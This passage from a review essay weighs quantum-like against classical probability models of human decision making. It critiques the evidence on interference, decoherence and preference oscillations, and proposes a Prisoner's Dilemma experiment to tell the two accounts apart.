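|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter states the group | 28% | 58% | 40% | 69% |
| Participant classifies the face | 33% | 53% | 37% | 61% |

In three of the four columns, the rate is closer to the middle when participants classify the face themselves, as we would expect if they sometimes change their minds. The exception, a narrow face classified as good, is the reason for the extra certainty. But if the top row gives the true attack rates, even complete certainty can lower this rate only to 40%, not to the observed 37%. If participants classified 17% of narrow faces as good, as in the original 2009 experiment, the predicted drop in attacks would be at most 1.4 points, compared with 4 points in the data. Fisher and colleagues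 found that their model and the quantum-like belief-action model fitted about equally well overall, which is possible because a fit can adjust all the attack rates slightly.

They then compared how many patterns each model could produce. The experiment used two kinds of face, and the experimenter either stated the group or asked for it, so there are four possible interference effects. Each can be positive, negative or absent, giving 81 patterns. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how strongly a model's predictions concentrate on a few of these patterns, so a higher value means a less flexible model.

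| Model | Patterns it can produce | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-like, with restricted payoffs for wide faces | 27 | 0.87 |
| Quantum-like, without the restriction | 81 | 0.66 |
| Classical, with one level of certainty | 9 | 0.91 |
| Classical, with extra certainty for narrow faces | 27 | 0.79 |

The restricted quantum-like model has a modest advantage over the classical model that can match the data, because it allows the same 27 patterns but concentrates on fewer of them. Without the restriction, the quantum-like model can produce any pattern.

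In a second comparison, *Comparing Classical and Quantum Probability Accounts of the Interference Effect*, Fisher, Borghetti and colleagues (2023) built a model in which memory follows classical probability but retrieval is noisy. Both this model and the quantum-like one could produce every pattern of interference. For all its parameter values, the noise model also predicts what Fisher and colleagues call the conditional attack probability equality. This apparently requires the attack rate for a given face and category to be the same whether the experimenter states the category or the participant chooses it. Earlier data violate the equality, with differences of 3 to 8 points in the table of attack rates.

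This is a failure for the noise model, at least in its present form. The quantum-like model does not predict the equality, so the data do not count against it, but they support it less than they would if it had predicted the differences. People who choose a category themselves may be less sure of it than people who are told it, and a noise model that included this doubt would not have to satisfy the equality.

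Neither approach has fully explained why interference appears for narrow faces and not for wide ones. Fisher, Stevens and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum & Context Effects*, accept that their classical models can account for interference in general but not necessarily for this difference. The quantum-like model reproduces the difference by assuming that the payoffs for attacking good and bad wide faces are equal and opposite, which makes interference impossible for those faces. The researchers planned another experiment with non-human stimuli to test whether the difference depends on what people already associate with human faces.

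## Have models with decoherence been tested on behaviour?

Researchers have fitted models with decoherence to preference ratings, eye movements and response times, often with better results than the simpler models they used for comparison. But in the two most detailed studies, they estimated the strength of decoherence from the same data it was meant to explain, and they did not fit classical models in which attention moves back and forth between options.

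### Why time matters

A single choice percentage cannot distinguish a state that has lost its coherence from one that never had any. Changes in preference over time are more informative. In *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model*, Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021) compare the classical account to wind blowing sand towards the edge of an enclosed area, where it piles up and stays. They compare the quantum-like account to wind pushing water, which rebounds from the edge and sloshes back and forth.

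Both kinds of model place preferences on a scale from "definitely the left option" to "definitely the right option". In a Markov random walk, a person moves up or down the scale each time they notice an advantage or a disadvantage. The average preference moves smoothly towards the better option and levels off. In a closed quantum-like model, which has no environment, the state rebounds from the ends of the scale, so the average never stops oscillating. In an open-system model, which has an environment, the oscillations die away.

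Some classical processes also predict oscillations that die away. *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making* notes that classical Markov models with three or more states can oscillate. A process that runs in a cycle can do this, although a random walk between neighbouring levels cannot. Suppose that people compare two options in a repeating cycle of twenty short steps, with their preference growing stronger over the first ten and weaker over the next ten. If each step takes a random time with the same average, people start together but gradually drift out of step. The average preference then oscillates, with each oscillation about 37% as large as the one before. Oscillations that die away are therefore evidence against a simple random walk, but not evidence of coherence.

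### Combining quantum-like and Markov change

Busemeyer, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Quantum—Markov Open System Models to Human Cognition and Decision*, combine the two kinds of change in one version of the master equation:

dρ/dt = −i(1 − w)[H, ρ] + w Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ(LᵢⱼρLᵢⱼ† − ½{Lᵢⱼ†Lᵢⱼ, ρ}).

The operator Lᵢⱼ moves a person from level j to level i, and γᵢⱼ sets how readily this happens. The weight w runs from 0, which gives a closed quantum-like model, to 1, which gives a Markov process.

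In a simulation with 101 levels of evidence between 0 and 1, the closed model's average oscillated between 0.50 and 0.75 indefinitely, while the Markov model's average rose steadily to 0.86. With w at 0.5, the combined model's average oscillated at first and then settled at 0.86 or 0.82, depending on which coefficients γᵢⱼ the researchers chose. Averaging the predictions of the two separate models would not produce this result, because the oscillation would continue.

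One option is to set the coefficients to the rates of an ordinary Markov process. The equation then becomes exactly that process when w is 1. But the Markov part no longer damps the coherences directly, and the equation can produce tables that are not valid density matrices. Busemeyer and colleagues say this has not been a major problem in the examples they examined. In their two-state example, however, the final table is valid only if the long-run probability of each answer lies between about 28% and 72%. Outside that range, it implies a negative probability for an answer to some other question.

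The other option is to set the coefficients to the probabilities of moving between levels over a fixed period. The coherences then decay and the density matrix stays valid, but the model needs an extra parameter and runs on a different time scale. Busemeyer and colleagues recommend trying both.

### Preferences that rise and fall

Kvam and colleagues tested the combined model in two experiments with real rewards. In the first, students saw two restaurant gift cards that differed in value, restaurant rating, meal cost and distance. After five seconds, one group chose a card and the other clicked a mouse button the researchers had specified in advance. Between 3 and 45 seconds later, both groups rated which card they preferred and how strongly. The second experiment used pairs of gambles, and every participant chose a gamble in some blocks of trials and only clicked a button in others.

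The researchers analysed the strength of preference, meaning the distance of a rating from the middle of the scale.

| | Gift cards | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 105 | 62 |
| Maximum strength | 30 | 10 |
| Average strength after a choice | 16.59 | 5.80 |
| Average strength without a choice | 17.06 | 5.65 |
| Change in the average over time, after a choice | 3.50 | 1.07 |
| Change in the average over time, without a choice | 5.28 | 0.56 |
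| Largest difference between conditions | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| When preferences were stronger without a choice | 8–12 seconds | 4–9 and 24–31 seconds |
| When preferences were stronger after a choice | 18–28 seconds | 16–22 and 34–37 seconds |

Kvam and colleagues conclude that preferences oscillate and that choosing makes the oscillations smaller. The gift card experiment is weak evidence for a regular oscillation because it had only six delays. The researchers fitted the averages with a six-coefficient curve, which can pass through any six values. Some of the coefficients clearly differed from zero, so preference strength varied with the delay in a complicated way. But even six unrelated values would change direction two or three times on average.

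The gamble experiment is a better test because its delays varied continuously up to about 50 seconds. It again showed oscillations and a difference between the conditions, although the largest difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Other results from the gift card experiment were not replicated. Choosing lowered the average strength of preference for gift cards but raised it for gambles. The average also changed about twice as much after a choice as without one. This is the opposite of what the researchers conclude, unless the two figures were swapped in the paper.

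Kvam and colleagues then fitted three models to the averages. The Markov model predicted a smooth rise that was the same whether or not people had chosen, so it reproduced neither the oscillations nor the effect of choosing. The closed quantum-like model reproduced both, but not the gradual strengthening of preferences in the gamble experiment. The open-system model reproduced all three patterns.

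It also had the smallest squared error, but this was inevitable because it includes the other two models as special cases. Its best score on adjusted R² is more informative, because that measure penalises extra parameters. Even so, it used six parameters to fit twelve averages in the gift card experiment, and the researchers estimated them again for the gambles instead of reusing any of the values.

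They considered classical models in which attention switches between the options' features, but did not fit one. They objected that such models do not predict how many switches occur or when, and do not explain why the switches should happen at similar times in different people or why an earlier choice should matter. The first objection applies almost equally to the open-system model, whose oscillation speed is also estimated from the data. The twenty-step cycle described above accounts for the similar timing, since everyone starts when the options appear. To explain why an earlier choice matters, it would need a further assumption, such as that people restart their comparison after choosing.

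### What the fitted weight means

Kvam and colleagues interpret the weight w, which they call α, as the degree of decoherence. Their best estimate was 0.23 for the gift cards (0.285 in their parameter table) and 0.64 for the gambles, so they describe the gift card preferences as more quantum-like. Busemeyer and colleagues had earlier reported weights of about 0.7.

But the published equations do not determine this weight. They multiply the Hamiltonian by 1 − w and the Markov part by w, but the overall size of each part is also free to vary, so rescaling the other parameters can cancel any change in the weight. The first row below gives the published values for the gift cards, and the other rows are calculated from them.

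| Weight | Quantum drift | Quantum diffusion | Markov drift | Markov diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.285 | 226.8 | 10.6 | 28.5 | 122.5 |
| 0.5 | 324.3 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 69.8 |
| 0.8 | 810.8 | 37.9 | 10.2 | 43.6 |

All three rows give identical predictions, so the same data could equally support a weight of 0.285 or 0.8. The data determine only the products of the weights and the other parameters. After weighting, Markov diffusion is 4.6 times quantum diffusion for the gift cards and 2.5 times for the gambles, so by this measure the gamble preferences are more quantum-like.

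This means that the experiments have not measured how much coherence people lose. It does not undermine the fit, which depends only on the products. The model also assumes that people gradually stop thinking about the options, so a preference could stop oscillating because attention faded. Researchers would need an independent measure of attention to separate this effect from decoherence.

### Confidence after a choice

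In 2015, Kvam, Pleskac and two colleagues found that making a choice can change later confidence. Nine participants watched moving dots and judged whether the dots were drifting left or right. In one condition, they chose a direction after half a second, kept watching, and then rated their confidence. In the other, they pressed a button specified in advance instead of choosing. The share of dots moving together ranged from 2% to 16%.

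In a Markov model, choosing reveals which side of the scale a person is on without changing their position. The overall distribution of confidence, combining people who chose left and people who chose right, should therefore be the same as without a choice. In a quantum-like model, choosing separates the "left" and "right" parts of the state, so they can no longer interfere with each other.

The two distributions differed significantly for the group as a whole and for six of the nine participants. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (2019), a follow-up by members of the same research team, again favoured the quantum-like model.

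The failed prediction follows from a wide class of Markov models, including those in which people process the dots differently later on. But as *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* acknowledges, the prediction depends on the assumption that the dots alone determine how confidence changes after the choice. After choosing, people might watch less carefully or favour evidence for their answer, and a classical model could include either effect.

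Neither experiment tested decoherence, because both used closed quantum-like models. The 2019 paper leaves an open-system version for later work and suggests that the speed of decoherence in that version might have to depend on how many dots move together. This dependence would be an improvement on a freely fitted rate, because experimenters control how many dots move together.

The same paper describes an earlier comparison that used choices and decision times. A Markov model did slightly better than a closed quantum-like model, but an open-system model did slightly better than the Markov model. Epping and colleagues have since developed further open-system models of response times. Response times can be a stricter test than averages, because a model has to predict how often people answer quickly or slowly as well as what they choose.

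### Eye movements during a difficult decision

Asking people for repeated ratings can change their preferences. In *Ambivalence in decision making* (2022), Rosner, Basieva and colleagues instead tracked the eye movements of 45 students in Zurich as they considered three dilemmas: whether a couple should buy a house, keep a stray dog or go to the cinema. Arguments in favour appeared on one side of the screen and arguments against on the other. For each dilemma, the students decided in their own time, then reconsidered for 15 seconds and decided again, giving 270 decisions.

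The model has three states of attention: "yes", "no" and "undecided". The Hamiltonian moves amplitude between "undecided" and the other two, which makes attention oscillate, while the environment moves the state from "undecided" towards "yes" or "no". The diagonal entries for "yes" and "no" give the predicted share of time that people look at each side. This model has four parameters, and a second version adds two for movement back to "undecided".

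They compared both versions with a pair of flat lines, which represent a constant share of attention to each side. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four-parameter model beats flat lines | 98 of 135 | 104 of 135 |
| Six-parameter model beats flat lines | 60 of 135 | 70 of 135 |
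| Total BIC advantage of the four-parameter model over flat lines | 1,599 | 2,621 |

The four-parameter model clearly fits better than flat lines, but flat lines are easy to beat. The model starts in the "undecided" state, so both of its curves begin at zero and then rise. Even if nothing oscillates, it can therefore match a change in looking early in a decision, which flat lines cannot.

The way the researchers smoothed the data also favours the model. Each point was a weighted average of all the earlier ones, so the first points averaged few observations and later points averaged many. If the observations were independent random noise, this smoothing would shrink their fluctuations to about a quarter of their initial size within two seconds. Eye movements are not independent from moment to moment, so the effect would be smaller, but it still resembles the shrinking oscillations the model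 predicts. Smoothing also makes neighbouring points similar, whereas the BIC calculation treats them as separate evidence, so the totals in the table exaggerate the model's advantage.

Other analyses gave some support for oscillations that die away. Moment-to-moment changes in attention became significantly smaller during five of the six types of decision (three dilemmas, each decided twice). In most cases, though, their size dropped quickly and then levelled off.

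Rosner and colleagues did not fit rival models of attention, and they accept that their results do not rule such models out. They suggest a simple alternative: people read one side, then the other, and go back once more to check. This would produce about three moves between the two sides, and the students averaged 3.0 in the first decision and 3.5 in the second.

The researchers also estimated, separately for each student and dilemma, the rates at which the environment acts. They interpret the environment as a person's general knowledge and beliefs, but did not vary either. A measure based on the fitted rates had a correlation of only 0.25 in absolute value with students' decisions, so the model explains little about their choices.

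Asano and Khrennikov returned to this experiment in *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making*, their 2026 paper with Irina Basieva. They asked whether the eye movements showed cognitive beats, in which the size of an oscillation slowly rises and falls. They concluded that the sample was too small and the recordings too coarse in time to tell. They reported no new experiment but called for denser measurements.

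### A test that could tell the accounts apart

A stronger test would measure the rate of decoherence in one task and use it to predict choices in another. The Prisoner's Dilemma would suit this test better than the two-stage gamble, where the disjunction effect has often failed to appear.

Researchers could first use a game with different payoffs, in which players wait for various times before choosing, with or without a distracting task. Suppose that the distraction halves the interference in 10 seconds, which implies a dephasing rate of about 0.07 per second. The researchers would then fix that rate and predict the results of a second game. Suppose also that, without a delay, players in the second game defect as often as those in Xin and colleagues' 2026 experiment. If dephasing acts on players' beliefs about the other player's move before they weigh the payoffs, the model predicts these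 defection rates:

| Delay with distraction | Known defector | Known cooperator | Move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 64% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 70% | 69.5% |
| 20 seconds | 80% | 70% | 72.3% |

The known rates matter as much as the unknown one, because all three would move towards 50% if distraction only made players careless. The test would need a large sample, because detecting the rise from 64% to 69.5% with 80% power takes about 1,150 people per delay if each makes one choice. Repeated choices would reduce that number.

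Shafir and Tversky's explanation suggests a different result. If players cooperate because they have not thought through each possibility, distraction should preserve or increase the disjunction effect, and quiet time to think should reduce it. Quantum-like modellers would have to say in advance whether distraction speeds up decoherence, since they could otherwise explain either result. They should also compare their predictions with those of classical models fitted to the same first game, including one with cycling attention and one in which uncertainty changes how people weigh payoffs.

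As a further check, after a long delay, some players would predict the other player's move before choosing their own, while others would choose first. If the two questions are incompatible and the players' beliefs about the move have fully lost coherence, predicting first should no longer change how often players defect. Choosing first should still change their predictions, because dephasing does not make the questions compatible. If players had instead settled on a prediction before being asked, answering either question first should not affect the answer to the other.
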